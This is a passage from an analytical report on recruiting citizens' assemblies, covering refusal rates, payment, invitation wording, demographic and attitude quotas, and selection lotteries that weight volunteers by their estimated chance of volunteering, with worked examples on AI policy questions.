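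Lack of confidence may matter more on some subjects than on others. One construction worker told Jacquet that he would give his opinion on a new roundabout but not on the social security system. People like him may well think an invitation to discuss AI is meant for somebody else. If those who feel unqualified are also those who use AI least, a panel will hear mostly from people who use AI.

Family and work could affect the results less directly. Young parents said they barely saw their families during the week, and self-employed people said they could not take time off for an assembly. Both groups could have distinct views on AI, for example on what a chatbot should say to a child or how far AI should replace paid work. A dislike of meetings is harder to connect with any particular opinion. People who dread being judged by strangers might care more about asking a machine an embarrassing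 question in private, but the interviews contain no evidence for this.

The interviews are a good guide to the kinds of reasons people have, but not to how common each one is. Jacquet looked for a varied sample rather than a representative one, and could talk only to refusers who agreed to be interviewed. More than half of the interviewees had been to university. The ten who had declined the G1000 were recalling a phone call from at least three years earlier. Alienated people are probably the least likely to agree to such an interview, so alienation may be a more common reason than the table suggests.

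### What people say they would do

The share of people who say in surveys that they would join a citizens' assembly is much higher than the share who accept an actual invitation. Walsh reports in *Can citizens’ assemblies save our ailing democracies?* that 54.5% of respondents to an Irish survey said they would "very probably" take part, the strongest answer available. The two Irish assemblies in the OECD database had acceptance rates of 10% and 7.5%.

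Walsh suggests that some respondents gave the answer they thought they ought to give. Others may have answered sincerely, but a hypothetical assembly has no date, so they didn't have to consider schedule conflicts or childcare. Even for a real event, the Brexit assembly in Manchester, more than half of the people who had expressed interest dropped out once they heard the dates and the payment. The people who answered the Irish survey had also already shown that they were willing to give their opinions when asked, and many people who receive an assembly invitation are not.

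Even if stated willingness exaggerates how many people will take part in an assembly, it seems to indicate which kinds of people will, at least by education and political interest. Walsh found that educated and politically interested people were more willing than others to take part, as they are in practice. Dissatisfied people were also more willing, including those who saw corruption in public life and those whose finances had worsened over the past year. But the alienated people in Jacquet's study, who seem rather similar, refused their invitations. Perhaps dissatisfied people like the idea of an assembly but refuse when the invitation comes from a government they distrust. The two studies were done in different countries, though, so their participants may differ.

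Support for assemblies is an even worse guide to who will attend. In *Public Support for Citizens’ Assemblies Selected through Sortition*, Pilet, Bol and colleagues asked 15,406 adults in 15 western European countries whether it was a good idea to let randomly selected citizens make decisions instead of politicians. The survey ran in March and early April 2020. Average support was a little below 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and was higher among people who were less educated, felt less competent in politics or had a low opinion of political elites.

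Education and political confidence thus have opposite effects on support for assemblies and willingness to join one. The people most in favour of handing decisions to ordinary citizens tend to be the least likely to accept a seat. These findings are consistent, because the survey asked about replacing politicians, not about giving up a weekend. A person may well want ordinary people to decide and still hope that someone else is invited. Organisers therefore cannot cite popular support for assemblies as evidence that the supporters take part.

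### Attempts to raise acceptance

Paying members is the most obvious remedy. The Good Council paid €1,200 a weekend, or €7,200 for all six, and 14.2% of the people invited applied, compared with the 5% or so that past experience had suggested. The Austrian government's climate assembly had paid €100 a weekend, and Haselmayer calculates that people were more than twice as willing to join the Good Council.

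Payment alone cannot explain the response to the Good Council's invitation, because members also got to give away a fortune, and newspapers around the world had covered the story. The French convention also offered a daily allowance, compensation for lost income and a letter to each member's employer, but only about 4% of the numbers contacted led to an interested person. To isolate the effect of money, an organiser would have to offer randomly chosen groups of recipients different amounts for the same assembly.

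Haselmayer found signs that money appeals to people whom assemblies usually miss. In a survey of 302 applicants, including the eventual members, financial motives mattered more to unemployed people, to those less interested in politics and to those who knew less about the subject. Yet the pool still had far too many graduates and too few people who thought wealth was fairly distributed. Without a comparable unpaid invitation, nobody can tell how much the payment reduced this skew.

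The high acceptance rate gave the council more applicants to choose from. It needed 12 members with only compulsory schooling and had 126 such applicants, and it needed 12 who thought wealth was fairly distributed and had 191. Climate Assembly UK, by contrast, had four volunteers who were unconcerned about climate change for about six places. A large pool therefore makes quotas easier to fill, even when it is no more representative than a small one.

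Bechtold and colleagues randomly assigned three versions of the invitation letter to the 14,999 people invited to the Austrian assemblies. The standard version asked for ideas and solutions, another asked for personal experiences, and a third stressed that people had different views and that those seldom heard should have a voice. The researchers expected the "voice" letter to attract more people because it demanded less of them. It raised acceptance by about 17% compared with the standard letter, and it brought the participants closer to the public in their sense of control. That increase is modest when few people accept to begin with, since a 4% acceptance rate would rise only to about 4.7%. The estimate is also imprecise, and the true effect could be close to zero.

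The researchers had hoped that the "voice" letter would work best on people without the Matura, but they report that it made this group less likely to accept. The evidence for this is weak because their analysis appears to compare less educated people who received the "voice" letter with everyone who received the standard one, including better educated people, who accept more often whichever letter they get. With a rough correction for this, their figures suggest that the "voice" letter raised acceptance slightly in both groups, and somewhat more among the better educated. In that case, it would have brought in more people without narrowing the education gap.

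Calling back people who hesitate might also raise acceptance, but the Belgian cases provide little evidence that it does. Recruiters for the G1000 telephoned people and called back those who hesitated, while the Climate Citizens Parliament only sent a letter, yet both had a 3% acceptance rate. The two events differed in many other ways, so callbacks may have helped more than this comparison suggests, especially since the G1000 asked people to travel to Brussels.

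Making assemblies a permanent part of government is a less promising remedy, given the low acceptance rates in Belgium and Ireland and the 44% in Georgia, which had almost no previous experience of assemblies. Spada and Peixoto also report 17.5% for an assembly in Bologna, in Italy, which had almost no previous experience either. Older cases collected by Jacquet vary just as widely, from 1% for some large American events to about 30% for a national assembly in Australia and an average of nearly 30% for 11 local juries in Spain. These cases are too few to rule out an effect of permanence.

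A permanent assembly could still persuade people who refuse invitations because they expect no impact, if governments acted on its recommendations. Spada and Peixoto doubt that permanence alone would make governments do so. They cite research showing that making participatory schemes official or holding them more often does not reliably give them more influence. People might have a better reason to refuse if governments ignored the assembly every year.

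Compulsory service would deal with refusal most directly. Courts in the United States already require jury service, but Spada and Peixoto cite a 2022 study by Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson as evidence that juries there still often contain too many white, older and educated people. Some people are missing from the lists that courts use, and courts excuse some of those they summon. Juries may still be much closer to the population than the 3% who answer a letter. But a government that compelled people to attend an assembly would need to check who was missing, as the organisers of a voluntary one do.

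## What quotas correct and what they miss

Organisers cannot make people accept an invitation, so they try to restore the balance by choosing carefully among those who did. Their main tool is the quota. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, state the rule exactly. Let n(a, v) be the number of panel members who have value v of trait a, such as "female" for the trait of sex. The panel meets the quotas if, for every trait and every value:

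minimum(a, v) ≤ n(a, v) ≤ maximum(a, v)

If 51% of a population is female, the organisers of a 40-person panel might accept between 19 and 21 women. They need this range because population shares rarely come to a whole number of seats, and because every member counts towards several quotas at once. A retired graduate from Leeds, for example, counts towards the quotas for age, education, region and sex.

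Organisers often call this stratified sampling, as Climate Assembly UK did, but statisticians normally use that term for a survey in which the researcher divides the whole population into groups that do not overlap, draws a random sample from each and, ideally, gets an answer from everyone drawn. The result would be right on average even without the groups, which only reduce chance variation, and often not by much. In the earlier example of 10,000 people asked whether an AI system should refuse to give medical advice, if all of them were willing to serve, a simple random panel of 40 would have a margin of error of about 15.5 points, and stratifying by education would cut it to 15.2.

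A minipublic's organisers apply quotas to volunteers and expect the quotas to remove the bias from self-selection as well as reduce chance variation. Whether the quotas remove that bias depends on whether the volunteers in each quota group hold similar views to the people in that group who didn't volunteer, which the organisers cannot observe.

### The within-group assumption

An education quota gives a panel the right number of graduates, but all those graduates are volunteers. Organisers can rely on the panel's opinions to match the population's only if, within each quota group, volunteers hold the same values on average as those who refuse. Statisticians call refusal "ignorable" when this is true, because the recorded traits then account for all the bias, and "non-ignorable" when volunteers and refusers with the same recorded traits still hold different values.

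In the medical-advice example, the assumption is false because supporters of the view were more willing to join than other people, among both graduates and non-graduates.

| Group | Share of recipients | Share of pool | Support among all recipients | Support among volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 40% | 70.3% | 60% | 75% |
| Non-graduates | 60% | 29.7% | 40% | 66.7% |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 48% | 72.5% |

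If the organisers now set a quota that gives graduates exactly 40% of the seats, expected support on the panel is 0.40 × 75% + 0.60 × 66.7% = 70%. That is 2.5 points lower than the 72.5% expected without the quota, but the true figure is 48%. A panel of 40 would have 28 supporters instead of 29, while a panel that reflected the true figure would have 19. A published table comparing the panel's education mix with the census would still show an exact match.

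With two groups, the effect of a quota is easy to calculate:

change = (group's share of population − its share of pool) × (support among its volunteers − support among other volunteers)

Here the first bracket is −30.3 points and the second is 8.3 points, which gives a change of −2.5 points. Both brackets have to be large for a quota to change the result much. Graduates were heavily over-represented, but the graduates and non-graduates who volunteered held fairly similar views, so changing the mix hardly changed the result.

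The remaining 22 points come from differences within the groups. Volunteers with degrees are 15 points more supportive than graduates in general, and volunteers without degrees are 26.7 points more supportive than non-graduates in general. Weighting these gaps by each group's share of the population gives 0.40 × 15 + 0.60 × 26.7 = 22. Organisers could reduce this remainder by adding quotas for other traits, but only if those traits help explain why supporters volunteered more often.

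Some quotas may therefore matter less than they appear to. In the citizens' assemblies on electoral reform in British Columbia and Ontario, 44% of members had university degrees, compared with about 20% of the population. Boulianne's *Beyond the Usual Suspects* recounts that Fournier and colleagues defended this result by citing a poll in which more and less educated respondents did not differ in their opinions on the policies. They concluded that a better-balanced assembly would have reached much the same views. Their reasoning holds if the poll was sound, but Boulianne points out that polls also tend to miss less educated people. Those who do answer may resemble the ones who join an assembly.

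### How a quota can create a bias

A quota that corrects a panel's composition can also make its opinions less representative of the public's. Suppose half of a city's adults use AI at work, and a panel has to decide whether the city should ban AI from its emergency call centre. 30% of users and 70% of non-users support a ban, so 50% of the city does. Some people volunteer for the panel because they worry about AI, and volunteers in both groups are 10 percentage points more likely to support a ban than their group as a whole. But users are more comfortable with the subject, so they volunteer more often and make up 75% of the pool. A panel drawn at random from this pool would, on average, match the city at 50% support, while a quota that made half the panel users would raise support to 60%.

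| | AI users | Non-users | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| True support for a ban | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Support among volunteers | 40% | 80% | |
| Support in the pool (75% users) | | | 50% |
| Support on a panel with equal quotas | | | 60% |

The pool's support for a ban matches the public's only because two errors cancel out. The pool contains too many users, which lowers support by 10 points, and its members are unusually worried, which raises it by 10 points. A quota of 20 seats each for users and non-users corrects the first error but not the second. The resulting panel of 40 looks more representative, but it has 24 supporters of a ban instead of 20.

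A quota makes the result worse only when the error from the mix of groups and the error within groups run in opposite directions, and the first is less than twice the size of the second. When both errors run in the same direction, as in the medical-advice example, the quota helps, though perhaps only a little. The organisers cannot tell which case applies because they do not know the opinions of the people who refused.

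An additional quota does not necessarily bring an assembly closer to the public's opinion, because it may correct one error that was offsetting another. That possibility does not justify abandoning quotas, since nobody should plan on two unknown errors cancelling out.

### Combinations of traits

Separate quotas for sex and age fix the number of women and the number of young people, but not the number of young women. A panel of 40 that must have 20 women and 20 people under 45 could meet both quotas with ten young women, ten young men, ten older women and ten older men. It could also meet them with 20 young men, 20 older women and no young women. Flanigan and colleagues warn that selection algorithms may systematically give people with some combinations of traits a very low chance of a seat, even when every published quota is met. If young women have distinct views on, say, sexual images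 made with AI, the panel could lack those views without anyone noticing.

Setting a quota for every combination of traits soon requires a very large panel. Spada and Peixoto imagine a population in which age, income, education and location each divide people into five equal groups, and gender divides them into two. That makes 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 1,250 combinations, so a panel needs at least 1,250 people to include each one. The median minipublic in the OECD database has 40. Replacing one of the five-way traits with one that marks out a minority of 10% raises the minimum to 2,500.

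Even these figures are optimistic. A random sample of 1,250 people from such a population would leave about 37% of the combinations empty, because others would appear more than once. And one person can hardly represent everyone who shares their age, income, education, location and gender.

Organisers therefore have to compromise. They can set joint quotas for a few traits and separate quotas for the rest. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) suggests, for example, controlling gender and race together and income on its own. Spada and Peixoto describe a similar practice among recruitment firms, which advise clients to pick two or three "hard" targets and treat the others as "soft". A panel of 50 could have one seat for each combination of five age groups, five levels of education and two genders, with a looser balance on income and location. Spada and Peixoto see no clear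 gain in representativeness from this practice and warn that the soft targets can introduce their own bias.

Each extra quota also rules out some panels, and eventually there may be none left. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) notes that even deciding whether any group of volunteers satisfies a set of overlapping quotas is NP-complete, which means that no known method is quick in every case. Organisers do find acceptable panels in practice, but they may have to loosen a quota.

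Some critics doubt that better quotas would be enough. EU-CIEMBLY, an EU-funded project, argues that assemblies often fail people who belong to several marginalised groups at once, according to CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens' assemblies* (2026). It recommends help with childcare, transport and digital skills, and facilitators who notice whose way of speaking dominates. These measures could affect who accepts an invitation and who speaks, which quotas don't change.

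### The case for quotas

Quotas are very good at preventing obviously lopsided panels. Even if a pool contained equal numbers of men and women, a simple lottery for 40 seats would give one sex 14 seats or fewer about 8% of the time. In the medical-advice example, a simple lottery would seat about 28 graduates when there should be 16. A quota reliably corrects both problems, and anyone can check that it has without assuming anything about the volunteers' opinions.

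Organisers can apply the same method to any pool. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) describes a panel of 145 selected from people who had rated AI systems' answers, with quotas on seven traits set to match the United States. The panel met every quota, and every group with a quota was within 4.4 percentage points of its target. This close match cannot show whether people who rate AI answers think like others of the same age and education.

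A second argument for quotas is that assembly members need to know how a policy would affect people in different circumstances. Someone who has spent years without a permanent address knows things about public services that a panel of homeowners may never think to ask about. They can contribute that knowledge even if their opinions are unusual among homeless people, so this argument depends much less on the within-group assumption than any claim about percentages does.

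It is also an argument for giving some groups more than their proportional share. A group that makes up 2% of the population would get one seat on a panel of 40, and its only member might find it hard to speak up. Boulianne describes an Irish deliberation about a proposed waste plant that recruited extra people from the district where it would be built, and a Canadian event on climate change that did the same for Indigenous and northern people. An essay in The Conversation draws on the political philosophers Anne Phillips and Iris Marion Young to argue that disadvantaged groups need enough members for others to take their views and internal disagreements seriously. For the very poor or the chronically ill, that may mean far more seats than their share of the population would give them.

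Giving disadvantaged people extra seats on a panel may improve its discussion, but it makes a simple count of the panel's votes a worse estimate of what the public thinks. An organiser who wants both a better discussion and a good estimate needs to say which groups received extra seats, and why.

Months often pass between selection and an assembly's first meeting, and *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) points out that members who drop out during that time can upset the balance the quotas achieved. Climate Assembly UK anticipated this by selecting 110 people when 105 would have filled its proportional targets. It used the other five places for very small groups and for people it thought more likely to leave, and it replaced those who withdrew early with the closest match in the pool. But a replacement who matches on every recorded trait may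 still differ from the person who left in ways that were not recorded. Boulianne cites a Finnish deliberation on immigration in which opponents of immigration were under-represented on the day.

### Whether demographic quotas balance attitudes

Kalayci and colleagues tested a version of the idea that a panel matching the population in age, region and education will also roughly match it in opinion. They treated 1,151 survey respondents in the United Kingdom as a pool and drew 250 panels of 40 people under each of four sets of rules, then measured how far the panels' levels of concern about climate change departed from the pool's. The mismatch can be expressed as the number of seats that would have to go to someone with a different level of concern for the panel to match the pool.

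| Selection rule | Average mismatch on climate concern | Seats out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple lottery | 9.4% | 3.8 |
| Quotas on seven demographic traits | 9.5% | 3.8 |
| Demographic quotas plus political party | 9.1% | 3.6 |
| The same quotas plus climate concern | 3.5% | 1.4 |

Using seven demographic quotas worked no better than using none. Adding a quota for party support made almost no difference, even though supporters of different parties differed in their concern about the climate.

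Kalayci and colleagues compared panels with the pool they were drawn from. A simple lottery would already match that pool on average, so quotas could only reduce chance variation. The study did not test whether quotas can correct the skew that self-selection introduces into a pool. Its result is still discouraging on that question, because changing a panel's demographic mix can shift its opinions only if the groups hold different opinions, and these seven traits seem to have been only weakly related to climate concern.

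A citizens' panel in Edmonton, Canada, met on six Saturdays to discuss the city's energy and climate policy. The organisers selected 66 people using quotas for nine traits, including age, education, income, disability and whether anyone in the household worked in the energy industry. They filled most of the quotas, but people with no more than a high school education made up 29% of the panel and 38% of the city.

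A separate telephone survey showed that the panel still differed from the public. Members were slightly more likely to believe that climate change was happening and that humans were causing it, and they were more trusting. They also paid more attention to climate issues and saw a larger role for governments, industry and individuals in dealing with them. Boulianne, who helped to design the recruitment materials and the survey, reports that people who denied climate change received invitations but chose not to come. The organisers could do little to correct this because only 101 people had returned consent forms. The telephone survey also had a low response rate, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than measured.

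An assembly can misrepresent political support in the same way. *Are local climate assemblies politically representative of the macropublic they represent* finds that a climate assembly in Herefordshire, an English county, had significantly fewer Conservative voters than a politically representative one would have had. Conservative voters also volunteered for three more recent climate panels less often than supporters of left-leaning parties did.

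### Setting quotas on attitudes

If demographic quotas do not balance attitudes, organisers can set quotas on the attitudes themselves. They put a question about the topic on the form that volunteers fill in, and reserve seats in proportion to the public's answers to the same question. Involve's *Representative*, part of a set of standards for citizens' assemblies, lists demographic selection as essential and attitudinal selection as desirable "where relevant".

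Organizers who set quotas for opinions need a survey to find out how common each opinion is, because no census asks about climate change or AI. People also refuse surveys, so the quota's target may contain some of the bias that the quota is meant to remove. Small changes in the survey's wording or timing can also change the target. Because AI products and public opinion about them are changing quickly, a survey on AI from two years ago could be a poor guide.

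Boulianne also cites a difficulty raised by Bächtiger, Setälä and Grönlund: many people may have no clear opinion on a scientifically complex issue before they discuss it. If an organiser asked people whether they were "concerned" about AI, nearly all of them would answer, but some would be thinking of their jobs, others of their children's homework, and others would tick a box at random. A quota based on these answers would balance the panel on a rather vague measure.

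A quota on an opinion also cannot provide evidence of how common that opinion is. Suppose the organisers of the medical-advice assembly learn from a survey that 48% of people hold the view, and reserve 19 of 40 seats for them. If the panel voted before any discussion, about 48% would support the view because the organisers had chosen members in that proportion. The quota gives the discussion a balanced start, which may be worth having, but any new information has to come from what members say during the discussion or from questions that the quota did not fix.

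The assumption that participants resemble the rest of their group also applies to quotas based on attitudes. A quota can secure seats for people who distrust AI, but those seats will go to people willing to spend several weekends discussing it, perhaps at the invitation of a company that makes it. They may be easier to persuade than the distrustful people who threw the invitation letter away.

### When almost nobody with the attitude volunteers

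Suppose a panel of 40 on AI needs four members who want the technology banned outright, and only five people in the pool of 300 hold that view. Each of the five has an 80% chance of a seat, compared with about 12% for everyone else. The lottery leaves out only one of the five, and someone with views unusual even among them could hold one of the group's four seats. Volunteers can also lie about their views more easily than about their age.

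Organisers can respond to a shortage by sending more letters. The Dutch government planned for shortages when it set up a national climate assembly. An explanatory note in Staatscourant's *Besluit van de Minister van Klimaat en Groene Groei* (2024), a decree in the government gazette, allows extra efforts to reach people with a trait that too few volunteers have, without repeating the whole lottery. Targeted outreach may fill the seats, but it relies on somebody's judgement about where to look instead of random invitations.

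Organisers can also combine the scarce group with the one most similar to it, as Climate Assembly UK did with its two sceptical groups. A wider category is easier to fill, but it does less to guarantee places for the scarce group. Leaving the seats empty would at least make the gap visible, but few organisers would want to explain it.

### Who chooses the attitudes

There is no obvious list of attitudes that a panel should match. The Edmonton organisers had survey data on many opinions and struggled to decide which should count. They eventually gave priority to whether people believed climate change existed. Spada and Peixoto ask whether organisers should also consider political ideology, personality, previous involvement in politics or decision-making style. They warn that an assembly may lose legitimacy if its organisers cannot justify their choice. The problem is worse when the organiser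 has a stake in the result. A company could balance a panel on general optimism about technology but not on trust in the company.

Organisers could ask the public which traits matter. Kalayci and colleagues showed 1,151 respondents pairs of invented assembly members and asked which of the two would represent them better. For a general assembly, sharing the respondent's party mattered most. For an assembly on climate change, a similar level of climate concern mattered most when the profiles did not mention party. In a second survey, 576 people saw profiles that included both traits. Party mattered most, followed by climate concern, and both mattered more than any demographic trait.

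Demographic traits still mattered, and more to some people than to others. For a general assembly, women were about 12 points less likely to choose a candidate of the other sex, and men were about 5 points less likely. The youngest respondents, aged 16 to 29, put the most weight on age.

These answers help show what people look for in one representative, but organisers have to choose a whole panel. One respondent made this distinction, doubting that ethnicity, gender or disability mattered for personal representation but still wanting those groups present. When the researchers asked what else would help, the most common suggestions were qualities such as listening and openness, for which nobody has population figures.

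### Assemblies that have used attitude quotas

Sweden's first two national minipublics allow a rough comparison of different quotas. The country's food agency recruited a panel on diet using quotas for geography and demographics. A later climate assembly added quotas for voting intention, across eight parties, and for how worried people were about the climate. It also paid members more. In *Who's in the Room?*, Daw compared members' answers before they deliberated with national surveys. The food panel differed significantly from the public on 9 of 16 questions, and the climate assembly on 3 of 26. The food panel's members were more concerned about the climate and more supportive of government intervention than the public.

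At the usual threshold for statistical significance, about one question in 20 would show a difference by chance, so the climate assembly did well. But the quotas may not fully explain this. The two panels had different subjects, payments and questions, and higher pay could have attracted a broader pool before any quota applied.

Three differences remained. Members of the climate assembly were more in favour of involving citizens in climate policy, felt more able to make a difference themselves and were more likely to expect the green transition to create jobs. One would expect the first two of people who agree to join an assembly, and quotas on party and worry did not remove them. Neither panel included the most extreme sceptics of climate policy.

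The Dutch climate assembly used five quotas, for age, sex, education, place of residence and opinion on climate policy. The government invited 70,000 people in November 2024, and more than 4,000 signed up. The climate ministry (Ministerie van Klimaat en Groene Groei) judged the volunteers diverse enough to select 175 members on all five traits. Just over a fifth of both the members and the Dutch public were unworried about climate change and wanted less climate policy. With such a large pool, the organisers seem to have avoided the shortage of sceptics that Climate Assembly UK faced, although the Dutch category of sceptics was also much broader than the UK's "not at all concerned".

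The opinion quota soon proved politically useful. Joost Eerdmans, a member of parliament, asked how the assembly could be representative when mainly people interested in the climate would sign up. In her reply, published in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Eerdmans (JA21)* (2025), the minister called the assembly a kind of Netherlands in miniature, including in its members' opinions and worries about the climate. Her reply addressed the balance of opinion, but Eerdmans had asked about interest, which is different because a person can care a lot about climate policy and want less of it. People who seldom think about the subject are probably a large part of any population, and none of the five quotas reserved seats for them.

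## Lotteries that favour people unlikely to volunteer

A quota secures seats for a group but does not determine which of its volunteers should have the best chance of filling them. In 2020, Flanigan and colleagues proposed giving volunteers a better chance the less likely people like them were to come forward. They wanted every member of the population to have the same overall chance of being invited, accepting and winning a seat.

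### Dividing by the chance of volunteering

Take again the city where organisers write to 5,000 graduates and 5,000 non-graduates, and 200 and 100 of them volunteer for 40 seats. A graduate's participation probability, q, is 4% and a non-graduate's is 2%. Since a non-graduate was half as likely to join the pool, they need twice the chance of a seat once they are in it. Flanigan and colleagues therefore make each volunteer's chance proportional to 1/q:

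chance of a seat = k × (1/q) / (sum of 1/q over the whole pool)

Here k is the number of seats, which is 40. For a graduate 1/q is 25, for a non-graduate it is 50, and the sum over the pool is 200 × 25 + 100 × 50 = 10,000. A graduate in the pool therefore has a 40 × 25 / 10,000 = 10% chance of getting a seat, and a non-graduate has a 20% chance. Among everyone who received a letter, a graduate's chance was 4% × 10% and a non-graduate's was 2% × 20%. Both equal 0.4%, or 40 seats among 10,000 recipients.

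The sum matches the number of letters because each recipient adds 1 to it on average. A recipient joins the pool with probability q and adds 1/q if they do. In effect, a graduate in the pool represents 25 recipients and a non-graduate represents 50.

An education quota produced these same chances in the first example. With several traits, the two methods give different chances, because q depends on a person's combination of traits, while separate quotas count each trait on its own.

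The formula gives each volunteer a probability of selection, but the organisers need to choose 40 people. The algorithm starts by treating each probability as a fraction of a seat. It then randomly shifts fractions between volunteers until everyone has either a whole seat or none, in a way that preserves each person's original chance of selection. The total stays at 40 throughout. Each group's total also stays fixed until only a handful of its members still hold fractions, so its final number of seats can differ from the expected number by at most the number of traits. With six traits, a group could get up to six seats more or fewer than expected, which is a looser limit than the quotas organisers normally set.

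The method also needs a large enough pool. If the kind of person least willing to volunteer is very rare among the volunteers, the formula can give each of those volunteers a chance of being selected above 100%, which is impossible.

### Estimating q without data on refusers

Organisers don't know anybody's q, because they usually have records only for the volunteers. Flanigan and colleagues fill the gap with a general survey of the population. For a single trait the calculation is short:

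q for a group = overall acceptance rate × (group's share of the pool / group's share of the population)

In the example, 3% of recipients accepted, and graduates are two thirds of the pool and half of the city. These figures give a q for graduates of 3% × (0.667 / 0.5) = 4%, without any record of who refused.

With many traits this breaks down. Climate Assembly UK recorded sex, age group, region, education, ethnicity and whether a person lived in a town or the country. Leaving aside climate concern and the few volunteers whose gender the survey could not match, these traits make 1,152 combinations, for a pool of 1,715 people. Most combinations would have one volunteer or none. Flanigan and colleagues therefore assume that q is a baseline multiplied by one factor for each trait:

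q = β0 × β(sex) × β(age) × β(region) × β(education) × β(ethnicity) × β(town or country)

Each factor lies between 0 and 1. It is as if a recipient tossed a weighted coin for each factor and volunteered only if all the coins landed heads. If the factor for a certain age group is 0.6, there is a 40% chance that something connected with being that age keeps the person away. The researchers choose the factors that best explain the differences between the pool and the survey, given the overall acceptance rate. The estimation method allows for the fact that some survey respondents would themselves have volunteered if invited.

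The model assumes that traits act independently, so that being young lowers the chance of volunteering by the same proportion for graduates and non-graduates. It also assumes that q depends only on the recorded traits, which is another form of the within-group assumption behind quotas. In the medical-advice example, if the organisers knew q for supporters and opponents separately, a 1/q lottery would seat the right number of supporters on average, 19 out of 40. If they estimated q from education alone, it would seat 28, as the education quota did.

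### The test on Climate Assembly UK

Flanigan and colleagues tried the method on the pool of Climate Assembly UK. The letters had reached about 60,000 people, of whom 2.9% volunteered. They compared the pool with 1,915 British respondents to the 2016 European Social Survey, weighted to correct for some of the survey's own refusals.

The estimated baseline participation rate was 8.8%. Of the traits that made people more willing to join, education had the strongest effect, followed by age, urban residence, sex and ethnicity. Living in the South West of England also raised participation substantially. The lowest estimate in the pool was 0.78%. The formula would give that person roughly a 24% chance of a seat, compared with about 2% for volunteers from the most willing groups.

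On average, each of the 25 trait groups came within one seat of its proportional share of the 110 places. Individual panels varied more, but no group was ever more than five seats from its share, and 18 of the 25 stayed within three. These deviations were far smaller than the theoretical guarantee allowed, but an organiser used to quotas with a margin of one seat might still find them hard to defend.

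To check the model, the researchers compared the pool it predicted with the real one. The two matched closely on each trait, but this is weak evidence for the model because the researchers had fitted its factors to those same traits. For a stronger test, they also compared pairs of traits, such as being young and having a degree, to see whether multiplying the factors gave badly wrong estimates for any combination. They found no serious problem.

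To study the chances of people who never volunteered, Flanigan and colleagues copied the survey's respondents until they had a population of 60 million. They gave each person the estimated q and drew 100,000 pools. The 1/q lottery brought everyone close to the equal chance of 110 in 60 million, or about 1 in 545,000, even with as few as 15,000 recipients. At about that point, the formula gives the least willing volunteers a nearly certain seat, so it can't raise their chances much further to compensate for a smaller pool.

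They ran the same simulation with the "greedy" algorithm then used by the Sortition Foundation, the nonprofit that recruited the assembly. This algorithm picks members one by one and tries to avoid choices that would make the quotas impossible to fill. People's chances ranged from below 0.5 to 1.3 times the equal chance. The algorithm raised the chances of people in several reluctant groups too little, and it lowered the chances of people in several willing groups too much. The comparison is slightly unfair because the greedy algorithm had to meet tighter quotas. But looser quotas would only have made it behave more like a simple lottery among the volunteers, which gives a person with a q of 0.78% about a quarter of the equal chance.

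All these results depend on the fitted model being correct. The simulated people volunteer with exactly the probabilities that the lottery corrects for, so the simulation was almost certain to favour the 1/q method once enough people were invited. It does show that 60,000 recipients were enough to keep chance variation small, and that the greedy algorithm would have treated people unequally even if the model were right. It is not evidence that real people's willingness to volunteer follows the model. For instance, if some people avoid both surveys and assemblies, the survey will undercount them, the estimate of q for them will be too high, and the lottery will give them too small a chance of selection.

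### What happened with climate concern

The main analysis left out climate concern, the one recorded trait that measured an opinion on the assembly's subject. The pool had only four unconcerned people, and giving the group its share would have required about 1.6 seats for each of them.

An appendix repeats the analysis with climate concern included. With 60,000 recipients, usable pools were so rare that everyone's chance of a seat was effectively zero, because the researchers assumed that an unusable pool produced no panel. The greedy algorithm also did badly, finding a valid panel in only 160 of 1,000 simulated pools. In 754 pools, there were fewer than the six unconcerned volunteers that the quota required, and in the other 86 the algorithm found no valid panel in 100 attempts.

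The 1/q lottery worked with climate concern included when the researchers simulated 600,000 recipients, ten times as many as the real assembly reached. At two eligible people per household, that would take about 300,000 letters. An organiser who wants to correct for the opinions that keep people away, as well as for education and age, would therefore have to pay for many more letters than the main results suggest.

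### What q means for one person

In the model, refusal is partly a matter of luck. That fits the people who told Jacquet they had a scheduling conflict, but those who distrusted the exercise would presumably refuse every time.

Suppose that 3% of a group would always accept and 97% never would. Recruiters would see the same 3% acceptance rate as if each member had a 3% chance of accepting, and the lottery would compute the same chances, but every seat for the group would go to the 3%. Flanigan and colleagues argue that even then the method is fair to the willing, because a person who always accepts keeps at least roughly the chance they would have had if the entire population had accepted. This should reassure a citizen who wants to take part and worries about being crowded out, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know what the other 97% think.

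The lottery may also be difficult to explain. A volunteer with a degree might ask why her chance was 2% when someone else's was 24%, and the answer would involve a survey, a statistical model and her education. Flanigan and colleagues acknowledge that most of the public would find parts of the method hard to understand, and that people may dislike it for deliberately lowering some volunteers' chances because of who they are.

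### Equal chances within the pool

A year later, in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) took the pool of volunteers and the quotas as given and made the volunteers' chances of selection as equal as the quotas allowed. This method is much easier to use because it needs no estimate of q, and so no survey. But equalising chances among volunteers can conflict with equalising them across the population.

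Suppose organisers invite 2,500 people from each of four equally large groups: older graduates, young graduates, older non-graduates and young non-graduates. Among older graduates, 8% accept. Being young halves the rate, and so does lacking a degree. Half of the 40 panel members must be graduates, and half must be older people.

| Group | Volunteers | Chance of a seat with 1/q | Chance when the lowest chance is as high as possible |
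|---|---|---|---|
| Older graduates | 200 | 5% | 6.7% |
| Young graduates | 100 | 10% | 6.7% |
| Older non-graduates | 100 | 10% | 6.7% |
| Young non-graduates | 50 | 20% | 26.7% |

Both lotteries meet both quotas. The 1/q lottery seats ten people from each group on average, matching the groups' shares of the population. The other gives 400 of the 450 volunteers the same chance, which seems fairer to them, but it seats about 13 older graduates and only 7 young ones.

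The algorithm in the last column, LEXIMIN, raises the lowest chance of selection as far as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. It builds up a collection of valid panels. At each step it finds the fairest lottery over the panels it has so far, then adds the panel that would improve that lottery most. It stops when no further panel would help.

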